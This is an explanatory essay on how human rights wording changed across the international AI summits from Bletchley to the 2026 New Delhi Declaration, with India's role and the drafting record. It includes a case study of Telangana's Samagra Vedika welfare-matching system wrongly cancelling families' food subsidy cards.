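# India, the Global South and human rights language at the AI summits

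## What are the AI summits, and what did they say about human rights before New Delhi?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. Companies, researchers and campaign groups also attend. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host sets the theme and the guest list, so the meetings have changed a good deal. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, put attendance at no more than 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley and more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris.

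Governments leave these meetings with joint statements that create no legal duty, and a state that ignores one faces no penalty. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Union treated the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument". It also records that the European Commission showed drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and delivered the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. A treaty would almost certainly have taken longer, because states normally have to ratify treaties at home.

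A summit statement shows which words governments were willing to sign, so people notice when the words change. The Paris signatories spoke of AI that is "human rights based". The New Delhi Declaration, a year later, does not mention human rights. One explanation is that governments of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) regard human rights language as a Western agenda. The first step in testing that explanation is to look at what India and the others had already signed.

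### Safety, development and human rights

These statements draw on three framings of AI policy. Safety framing focuses on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Development framing focuses on growth, skills, public services and fair access to the technology. Human rights framing focuses on the duties that states and companies owe to individuals under human rights law, and on remedies for people whose rights they breach.

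The difference shows in a welfare system that uses software to decide which benefit claims to pay and which to investigate for fraud. Britain has a similar system. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* noted that an official analysis found that claimants' age, disability, marital status and nationality influenced decisions to investigate, though the department in charge saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment.

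A minister focused on safety would want tests before launch, protection against attackers and an official able to overrule the software or switch it off. If the system relied on a large general-purpose model, the minister would also want evidence about that model's behaviour. Safety talk at the summits has mostly concerned the most capable models, so a simple fraud-scoring program might not come up. A minister focused on development would ask whether the system pays people faster and more cheaply, whether it works in the languages claimants speak, and whether the country has the data, computing power and engineers to run it. A minister focused on human rights would start with the woman whose payment stopped, and ask whether she can find out why, whether her nationality counted against her, whether she can appeal to a human being and then to a court, and who has to put things right.

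These ministers would agree on much, but they would disagree about a system that works well on average. If the software speeds up payment for 99 claimants in 100 and wrongly cuts off the other one, a development ministry can fairly report a success. But the claimant who was cut off still has a complaint, which faster payments to the other 99 do not resolve.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that Britain convened the first summit to find next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) still mentions human rights three times. The signatories welcomed international efforts "to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms" and wanted AI in public services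 to help people enjoy their human rights. They also put the protection of human rights first in a long list of matters that need attention, including fairness, privacy and accountability.

None of the three passages assigns anyone a task. The passages on frontier AI are more definite, setting an agenda of shared research into risks and national policies based on that research. In the declaration, the signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. Twenty-eight countries, including India, and the European Union were represented.

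The Seoul summit produced two main political texts, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union, but not India, signed the first, in which they called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights".

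India did join the second text, a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, which mentions human rights twice. In a passage on chemical and biological weapons, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, including "international human rights law, in accordance with each state's obligations". They also recognised AI's potential to help protect human rights, but did not mention there the ways it might breach them. Elsewhere they praised automated procedures in welfare and other public services for improving "citizen experience", terms a development ministry would also use for the welfare system described above.

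At Seoul, the smaller group of leaders named democratic values and the rule of law in their text. The ministers' statement leaves out both but includes human rights. So does the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories included China and Saudi Arabia. On this small sample, human rights was the part of the vocabulary that a large and politically mixed group could still accept, at least in a general form. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Seoul summit that AI governance should have human rights "front and center", China Daily reported, but neither Seoul text goes that far.

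### The Paris statement

The full title is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, dated 11 February 2025. The copy that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. (Some press reports counted 61.)

The best-known phrase in the Paris statement is in its second paragraph, where the signatories wrote that the summit had laid out an open and inclusive approach "that will enable AI to be human rights based", as well as human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. They also called the approach "multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, researchers and civil society take part as well as governments. The statement does not define "human rights based". The phrase is closer to a forecast than a promise, since it describes what the approach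 will make possible without committing any state to act. The same sentence also covers development, citing the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity.

The statement then lists six priorities, followed by three actions, none of which mentions human rights. One priority repeats most of the earlier adjectives, stating that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but omits "human rights based".

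A later paragraph on governance mentions human rights again, in more exact legal terms. The signatories underlined the need for "a global reflection" on questions such as "respect of international laws including humanitarian law and human rights law". The list continues with the protection of human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. This is the only place where the statement refers to human rights as law. But the signatories called only for reflection here, and human rights law was one item in a list that also included innovation.

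The development content is more concrete. The first priority is to make AI more accessible to reduce digital divides, the gaps in access to technology between and within countries. The first action is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, intended to support shared digital resources and give technical help with data, models, computing power, talent and financing. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* puts the investment in Current AI, a public interest initiative from the summit, at 400 million US dollars. The signatories also used some language close to national sovereignty. They affirmed that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" and backed open models that comply with each country's own framework.

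A draft dated 30 January, well before the leaders arrived, already contained both passages on rights, worded exactly as in the final version. Transformer's *Leaked* printed the full draft, which does not show who proposed the passages or whether anyone objected earlier.

Observers disagreed about the summit and its declaration. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, welcomed the declaration in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* as a move away from talk of existential threats and towards values such as human rights and inclusivity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, thought the organisers had all but cut out discussion of risk, including the harms that AI already causes. Both have a point, because Ó hÉigeartaigh was assessing the whole event rather than the declaration alone.

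The speeches contained less about rights than the text did. Caroli pointed out that President Emmanuel Macron described the European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out fundamental rights, which had been central to the European Union's approach since 2020. Any decline in rights language in early 2025 therefore included Europe.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

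Britain and the United States, two of the governments most involved in the earlier summits, stayed off the list. The available evidence does not support the idea that Britain did so because it disliked the words "human rights based", and it leaves open whether this was the United States' reason.

A British government spokesperson explained the refusal on the day, saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) said that Britain agreed with much of the text and had tried to get wording that balanced opportunity with security. In April a member of the House of Lords asked which words the government had wanted removed. The minister, Lord Vallance,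 did not name any and offered to write with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from a different peer with a letter that repeated the points about clarity and security almost word for word.

None of these answers refers to human rights. In September 2024 the same British government had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance*. A government willing to sign that treaty is unlikely to have balked five months later at an adjective in a non-binding declaration. Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it, and the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the US's reasons for not signing, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and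 UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

The Law Gazette reported that Washington declined to give its reasons. The closest thing to an official explanation is US Vice-President Vance's speech in Paris. In his *Remarks* (2025), Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and demanded that AI stay free of "ideological bias". He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

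Press reports of the other American objections do not quite match. The Wire relayed a Financial Times account in which an unnamed official said the Americans disagreed with the phrasing on international collaboration and multilateralism. Caroli also listed references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment among the objections. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in the Times that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it refers several times to the UN and includes a passage on AI and the environment.

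None of these accounts mentions the human rights wording, but it may still have been a factor. An administration hostile to language about diversity might well have disliked the reference to gender equality in the same sentence. The United States had signed the Council of Europe convention, but under President Biden, so that signature is poor evidence of the Trump administration's views.

### India as co-chair

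India had a prominent role in Paris, but it is unclear how far it was involved in drafting the statement. PMIndia's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, the Indian government's release, describes Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chairing the summit with Macron and giving the opening address at the plenary session. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, credited the two co-hosts with securing China's signature. Neither account identifies who wrote the statement. However, the leaked draft has "Co-chaired by France and India" at its head and the phrase "human rights based" a few lines below, so India put its name to a text containing that phrase, first as co-chair and then as a signatory.

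In his own speech, transcribed on PMIndia, Modi called for global efforts to set "governance and standards that uphold our shared values, address risks and build trust", but he did not mention human rights. He said governance also meant promoting innovation and ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. He asked for open-source systems and technology rooted in local ecosystems, and he offered others India's experience with digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems it has built for 1.4 billion people.

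Modi did talk about bias, and on this subject his framing comes close to that of human rights. His example was an image generator that, when asked for a person writing with the left hand, will probably draw a right-handed one, because right-handed people dominate the training data. He treated bias as a fault in the product that engineers can fix with better data sets. Human rights lawyers would recognise the problem, but they would call some cases of it discrimination and ask who is accountable to the person affected.

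S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, told reporters in Paris that the "focus has to be primarily on innovation, and regulation currently is secondary", and that existing laws already covered some of what AI regulation would. He called the summit a "re-balancing" of the approach to AI and thought the time was right for India to host, as Modi had offered that day. In *PM Modi’s Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (2025), Modi also asked the Global Partnership for AI, an intergovernmental body, to take more account of the Global South's "priorities, concerns and needs".

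## What did the New Delhi Declaration say, and why did it leave human rights out?

As host of the next summit, India could build the agenda that Modi had asked for in Paris. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describes how India wanted to move the conversation from safety to using AI in farming, health care, education and government. The summit drew more than 300,000 registrations, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing from the advisory firm DGA Group. Analysts who attended wrote in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) that it was more of a trade show than a policy conference.

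### India's agenda

India grouped the agenda under three themes, or "sutras": People, Planet and Progress. People covered skills, jobs and the languages that AI handles badly. Planet covered the energy and other resources AI consumes, and Progress covered wider access to computing power, data and open models. Seven working groups, which India called "chakras", did the detailed work on training people, reaching groups that technology tends to leave out, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, AI in science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

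Modi added a slogan, the "MANAV Vision for AI", which used a Sanskrit word for humanity to present AI as a means of inclusive growth, according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*. Nachiappan (2026) argues in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* that India also talked about affordable access and "democratisation" to hedge against a future in which rich countries write the rules, and to signal that governance should not come to mean restrictive regulation.

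This agenda did not rule out human rights. A working group on inclusion covers many of the same people as anti-discrimination law. But a slogan about humanity only states whom AI should serve and gives no individual a claim against anyone. None of the seven working groups was about rights, and the declaration's sections follow the working groups one by one.

### What the declaration contains

The final text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of endorsers, is about 900 words long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It has a preamble, a short section for each of the seven working groups and a conclusion. In most sections, the signatories explain why a subject matters and then "take note of" something voluntary that the working group produced. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without adopting it.

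The full text of the New Delhi Declaration does not contain the terms "rights", "safety", "risk", "harm", "privacy", "international law" or "United Nations". It also omits "inclusive", "ethical", "transparency", "fairness" and "accountability". The Fortune report *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the declaration contains no passage on either.

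The signatories recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable, "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI" for their citizens' benefit. On trustworthy AI, they recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". That last phrase is about as close as the declaration comes to addressing the problem of the woman whose welfare payment stopped.

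They also promised to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". The Paris signatories had said that countries should own their transition strategies, but the New Delhi wording is blunter. Governments could also agree on it easily because they could mean different things by "sovereignty". DGA Group reported that President Macron spoke in New Delhi of "sovereign AI" as freedom from a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model. The American delegation used similar words to sell American technology.

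The New Delhi Declaration contains less safety language and less human rights language than the Paris statement. An explanation that covers only human rights would therefore leave most of the change unexplained.

### What the drafts show

As before the Paris summit, European Union officials circulated drafts to member states, and their documents give the best view of the drafting. The Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that by 15 January the European Commission was planning to join talks on a declaration. The first public draft is in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper of 10 February, nine days before the leaders met.

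That draft already lacks all seven search terms. It differs from the final text only in small language changes, such as "to fostering" becoming "to foster". The Council of the European Union's second *AI Impact Summit Declaration* paper (2026), dated 13 February, contains the same wording, ready for the Commission to endorse.

The declaration came out later than expected. Journalists expected it on Friday 20 February, but Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, told them that day that there was "huge consensus" and that India was "just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. It had still not appeared on Saturday afternoon, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026), and Nolan put its release late that evening. The draft of 10 February already contained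 no human rights wording, so India did not use the extra day to trade such wording for signatures.

What happened before 10 February is much less clear. The working paper is labelled "revised", so an earlier version must have existed, but neither that version nor any written comments from the Commission or the member states appear to be public. DGA Group says in a briefing that some provisions appear to have "been softened under external pressure", but it gives no sources for this and does not name the governments that applied the pressure. Its examples are the absence of "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's own speech, and the renaming of a proposed "AI Safety Commons" as the "Trusted AI Commons".

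The documents support at least part of this account. Singh and colleagues refer to a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The new heading and the new name for the commons both appear in the draft of 10 February, so whoever wanted these changes had secured them by then. Human rights wording may have been cut at the same stage, or India may never have written any.

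The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) recorded no reservation and did not mention human rights, though the EU might have been expected to insist on human rights language. DGA Group reports a European objection that some of the summit's products duplicated existing UN mechanisms. It is unknown whether European officials asked for human rights language in private and failed to get it.

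### How many governments endorsed it?

Published totals differ mainly because governments kept joining. Vaishnaw reported more than 70 signatories on 20 February. The count was 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) put the combined total of countries and organisations at 89 on 23 February, and Telangana Today's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put it at 91 a day later.

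The latest list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects. An older official list of 89, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lacks Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which joined last.

A few figures are wrong because they add organisations that the total already included. Singh and colleagues at one point give 92 countries plus the European Union and IFAD, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries plus the European Union.

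### Did India want the widest possible agreement?

No public record shows who opposed human rights wording in the New Delhi text, or whether any government proposed it. Existing explanations are all inferred from what governments said and signed around the same time.

One explanation for the omission is that India wanted as many signatures as possible and avoided anything that might put a government off. Vaishnaw's remark shows that numbers mattered to India, and the United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the declaration. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, thought the breadth was "by design". Bologa argued that a text built from shared repositories, playbooks and guiding principles creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, so governments give up little by endorsing it.

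This explains well why the declaration is thin overall. It is less convincing as an explanation for the omission of human rights, because governments as wary of the subject as those of China and Saudi Arabia had already signed summit texts that mentioned it. Russia and Iran had signed neither the Bletchley nor the Paris text, but that is weak evidence of what either country would refuse, because hosts choose their guests. India could probably have repeated a vague phrase about human rights from the Bletchley text and lost few signatures.

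The United States was the obvious exception, having refused to sign the Paris text. Britain had also refused, but its explanations never mentioned human rights. It had asked for more clarity on global governance, yet it then endorsed a New Delhi text that offered even less, which suggests that it had other reasons for refusing in Paris. If human rights were left out of the New Delhi text to attract signatures, the aim was probably to get the United States to sign.

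### Did the text follow American preferences?

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, led the American delegation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told the other governments: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all states that was due to first meet that July, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He also criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". He proposed instead "real AI sovereignty", meaning "owning and using best-in-class technology", preferably American. He did not mention human rights.

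MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, observed that the declaration's passage on industry-led measures and innovation matched views the Trump administration had already advanced. The Brookings analysts inferred from the American endorsement that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies.

The declaration seems to fit American preferences even more closely when compared with the objections that the press attributed to the Americans in Paris. The New Delhi text contains nothing on inclusivity, risk or the United Nations, and it addresses the environment mostly through a call for energy-efficient systems. But the reported American objections did not include human rights.

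India was also moving closer to the United States in other ways. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for silicon, critical minerals and other materials for AI hardware. S. Krishnan, the electronics ministry official who had called regulation "secondary" in Paris, was one of the signatories, according to Gulf Today (2026). The two countries signed a bilateral statement on AI at the same event. The text printed by Kerala Kaumudi said they wanted to move "beyond the paralysis of fear" and pursue an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", with "pro-innovation regulation" as one of their shared priorities. The relationship has continued to develop, and in November 2026 India joined nine other countries in a further pact on minerals, chip design and energy, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*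 (2026).

India had little reason to argue over the declaration's wording when it was about to join Pax Silica, an American alliance. The Wire reported that India received its invitation in January, the month in which the Commission was preparing to join talks on the declaration. But this motive does not show that India gave anything up, and some evidence points the other way. Britain belongs to Pax Silica and has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, so membership does not require silence on the subject.

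The Trump administration has also accepted human rights language in some settings. Two days after the Paris summit, Trump and Modi issued a joint statement describing their countries as democracies that value "freedom, the rule of law, human rights, and pluralism" (narendramodi.in, *India – U.S. Joint Statement*, 2025). The Brookings analysts pointed out that the administration's own guidance of April 2025 tells federal agencies using AI to keep strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Neither document is a close parallel, since a compliment between allies and a domestic instruction don't set an international standard for AI. But they make it unlikely that Washington would reject every text that mentions human rights.

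The American explanation could hold even if nobody objected to human rights. The Paris statement listed human rights alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and safety. Anyone who started from that text and cut the passages Washington was known to dislike could easily have cut human rights with them. This is conjecture, and only the missing early draft could confirm it.

### Did India prefer a text without human rights?

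India may not have wanted the wording. Its domestic AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics ministry published in November 2025, include "Innovation over Restraint" among seven principles and advise relying on existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law for now. Krishnan had told reporters something similar in Paris. Before the summit, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a paper from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, recommended voluntary mechanisms and results that served India's strategic interests. Nachiappan thinks India wanted to shape international norms on access and technological sovereignty "without committing to a binding global regime".

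India may also have had a domestic reason for caution. Nachiappan warned that the country's new prominence would draw attention to its own use of AI, including surveillance, exclusion and automated decisions. Human rights wording would have given critics a standard to cite on all of these. But Nachiappan does not claim that this affected the drafting, and no minister has said so.

India's preference alone does not easily explain the declaration, which is thinner than India's own policy. The November guidelines include fairness, accountability and safety among their principles, but the New Delhi text includes none of them. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push for safety to be included, which sounds more like a concession, or indifference, than a demand to leave it out.

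India's later agreement with Japan suggests that the declaration may have left out safety and human rights for different reasons. Japan had co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. The *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, which the two prime ministers issued later in 2026 and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, calls for "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and discusses risk at length. India was therefore willing to use safety language when it was negotiating only with Japan, and the pressure to remove it in New Delhi probably came from elsewhere. The joint statement does not mention human rights either, even though Japan had little obvious reason to object, but a document about chips, research and exchanges of engineers is not the most natural place for them.

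Yet India did use the words "human rights" that July, five months after New Delhi, at the first meeting of the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said that AI governance must "uphold human rights", preserve human oversight and prevent misuse, according to ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to the phrase. India seems to consider it suitable for the United Nations but optional in its own summit text. If so, perhaps nobody had to remove the words in New Delhi. India had organised the text around working groups on other subjects and wanted an American signature, and no government seems to have made its own signature conditional on including human rights.

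## Can promises of development and access do the work of human rights commitments?

A government that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration could defend the missing human rights language by arguing that access should come first, because people without access to AI gain nothing from it. Critics answer that AI can harm people who have never used it. Both claims are true, and a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana is a useful case for weighing them.

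### The case for putting development first

Only 36 percent of people in Africa use the internet, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited in Tech Policy Press' *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*. People who are offline, or whose language the models handle badly, get little from AI even if the law protects them well. Large countries are short of equipment too. Singh and colleagues write that India generates nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has only about 3 percent of global data-centre capacity.

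Supporters of this view also object to who sets the agenda. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD (2025), pointed out that a few multinationals lead AI development, and that smaller countries may be "subject to decisions made elsewhere" because they lack the means to regulate these companies. In a May 2026 brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, Narayanan and Danish argued that recent high-level AI events had pushed many developing countries' priorities aside. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, called for these countries to set their own priorities instead of responding to frameworks from elsewhere.

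The development case is most persuasive when it draws on human rights law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which India joined in 1979, covers the rights to social security, health, education and the benefits of scientific progress. States that join it commit to achieving these rights gradually, as far as their resources allow. To do this, a poor state needs clinics, teachers and, increasingly, software, as well as laws. If AI helps a rural clinic diagnose patients more accurately, that is progress on the right to health. On this view, the governments in New Delhi were working on human rights even though they didn't use the term.

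The New Delhi signatories spoke of enabling "all countries" to use AI, but rights under the Covenant belong to people, and a country can acquire a great deal of AI and still leave some of its citizens worse off. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, thought India had narrowed "democratisation" even further, to better access to data and infrastructure for domestic companies. The declaration also promises no money. UN Secretary-General Guterres called at the summit for a 3 billion dollar fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, according to the South Centre brief, but the signatories did not commit to paying into one.

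### What the critics wanted

Few of the critics opposed the focus on development. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said he was happy that the summit was in India, because AI tools should be developed and used everywhere. In an interview, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (Sharma, 2026), he described AI as a tool for exercising power, for good or ill, and human rights as the framework for controlling that power. He wanted companies to carry out human rights impact assessments, which examine whom a product might harm and how, when they design, launch and market AI tools. He compared this to the testing that companies have to do before they sell medicines.

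WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document abuses, also welcomed India's interest in the informal economy and cheaper computing power. But its *Trust in What We See* (2026) called a development framing without human rights "incomplete", and warned that "safe and trusted AI" is not the same as AI that respects rights. It argued that human rights law gives companies and officials fairly predictable obligations, whereas they can interpret "trust" as they like. India's new rules on AI-generated media, which took effect during the summit, give platforms as little as three hours to remove some content, and WITNESS feared that platforms would take down legitimate material as well. A government could describe such rules as building trust without addressing their effect on free expression, which a human rights lawyer would ask about.

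The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) focused more on companies and workers. IHRB's *India AI Summit* (2026) found that the programme of more than 500 sessions had little or nothing on the people who label data and moderate content, often for low pay through subcontractors, or on informal workers with almost no access to retraining. The institute wanted companies to have a legal duty to look for and remedy abuses in their operations and supply chains.

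Amnesty International's criticism is the hardest to reconcile with India's agenda. In Amnesty's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments*, Erika Guevara Rosas said that the summit's talk of sovereignty, innovation and "democratisation" was feeding a race for power and growth. Amnesty wanted binding rules that prohibit technologies incompatible with human rights. Such a ban would make governments give up some planned projects, whereas they could accept impact assessments and still pursue all of them.

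Days before the summit, the Internet Freedom Foundation (an Indian digital rights group) and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published a joint report comparing India's summit language with its use of AI at home. The Center's announcement of the report, *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), describes police forces using facial recognition without independent oversight, and a plan in Maharashtra state to identify alleged illegal immigrants from their speech. It also accuses the ruling party of spreading AI-generated videos that demonise Muslims. The two groups argue that India's governance guidelines leave the people whom AI harms most to gather the evidence themselves, but don't require the transparency they would need to do so.

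The central government does not appear to have responded publicly to the report. The closest thing to a response is the guidelines' preference for innovation over restraint when other things are equal, a condition the two groups would presumably say is not met.

Critics also complained about who could take part. India accredited civil society events and opened the summit to the public, but organisers kept civil society out on the day Modi spoke, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). The South Centre brief praised the summit as an "inclusive, democratic space" and cited its attendance of more than half a million. These accounts are compatible, since a summit can admit a huge crowd without giving it a say in the outcome. Hickok and colleagues found similar limits at the earlier Bletchley and Paris summits.

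### How a data match can cost a family its food

Telangana's Samagra Vedika system combines records on the state's more than 30 million residents from as many as 30 government databases. The state built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police and began testing it on subsidised food the same year. By 2018 it covered most welfare schemes. India's Economic Survey praised it in 2019, according to Amnesty International (2024), and other states have since built similar systems.

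Government departments record the same person in different ways. Amnesty's example is a man who appears as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one database and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. A search for identical names would not link these records, so the state uses a technique called entity resolution. The software first cleans the records and groups those that look alike. It then compares pairs by name, address and date of birth, and estimates how likely each pair is to belong to one person. Finally, it combines the likely matches into a single profile.

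Eligibility rules then apply to the whole profile. For example, a family that owns a four-wheeled vehicle cannot hold a food security card. If the software attaches a stranger's car to a poor man's profile, his family looks ineligible even though every original record is correct. A stricter matching standard would prevent some of these errors but miss more people who do own cars. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, argued that governments have an incentive to choose the looser standard because they need to find enough fraud to justify the system's cost.

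Bismillah Bee, a widow in her sixties who peels garlic for a living, lost her subsidised food this way, according to *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. Her family's card had entitled them to rice at one rupee a kilogram, against about 40 rupees in the market. Officials cancelled the card in 2016, left her renewal application pending for four years and rejected it in 2021 because the family supposedly owned a car. The software had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, Bee traced the real owner. Officials admitted the error but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which the investigation found was untrue.

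It is hard to say how many families the system has wrongly cut off. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but some of those cancellations came before the software. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check cancelled cards through field visits. By July officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. The investigators treated this as a minimum error rate. The figures suggest that thousands of eligible families lost their cards, but they are weaker evidence of the error rate among all cancellations, because they cover only people who applied for a check. Some of those people may also have lost their cards for reasons unrelated to the software.

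Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state government's IT department, replied to Al Jazeera that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and "led to corruption". He said Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable, and that departments had tested it and found it very accurate. His point about corruption matters, since a family that has to bribe an inspector has lost its rights too. His claim of transparency is weaker, because the state refused to release the source code, saying the supplier had rights over it. Amnesty also spent a year trying to audit the software but could not get access.

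### What would access and rights each give the family?

Promises of access could help Bee indirectly. Better language technology might distinguish Indian names more reliably, and shared testing tools might help the state find bad matches before it cancels cards. Reducing these errors would keep some families from going hungry. But a pledge to give India better AI does not entitle Bee to anything if the improved software still misidentifies her husband.

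At that point, a human rights duty would require the state to notify her before stopping the food, which it often did not do. The state would also have to give its reasons, including the registration number of the supposed car, so that she could challenge the match. She could appeal to an official with the authority and time to overrule the software. Officials in Telangana could already overrule it, but they had to supply reasons and evidence, so it was easier to accept the result. If she won, she would get her card back and, ideally, compensation for the food she had missed. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) says governments should also assess the risks before they introduce a system, and drop it if they cannot reduce them enough.

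India already had some of these protections. Food subsidies are a legal entitlement there, and the Supreme Court made the state recheck its cancellations. Yet Bee had gone without subsidised food for more than seven years when Al Jazeera published her story. Another excluded woman, Maher Bee, won a High Court ruling that she was eligible, but she had to wait until the state next issued cards. Legal rights helped these families more than anything else did, but slowly and only with a non-profit's support.

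### What has happened in Telangana since

The state has since issued many more cards, though in January 2024 it was still using the same software to process new applications, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). It began distributing more than 560,000 new cards in July 2025, which brought the total to about 9.6 million households, as South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025) reported. In August 2026 it launched cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026). The new cards are a real gain in access, but it is unclear whether Bismillah Bee's family has benefited.

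The state plans to automate more. In May 2026 Chief Minister A. Revanth Reddy ordered a "Unified Card" for every citizen, with an AI-based system to profile benefit recipients, according to News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create “one stop multi purpose Unified Card* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana* reported that the state's case for the card includes greater transparency. One aim is to eliminate "human interface" in welfare delivery. This might reduce corruption by inspectors, but it could also remove the official who might have visited Bee's house and seen that there was no car.

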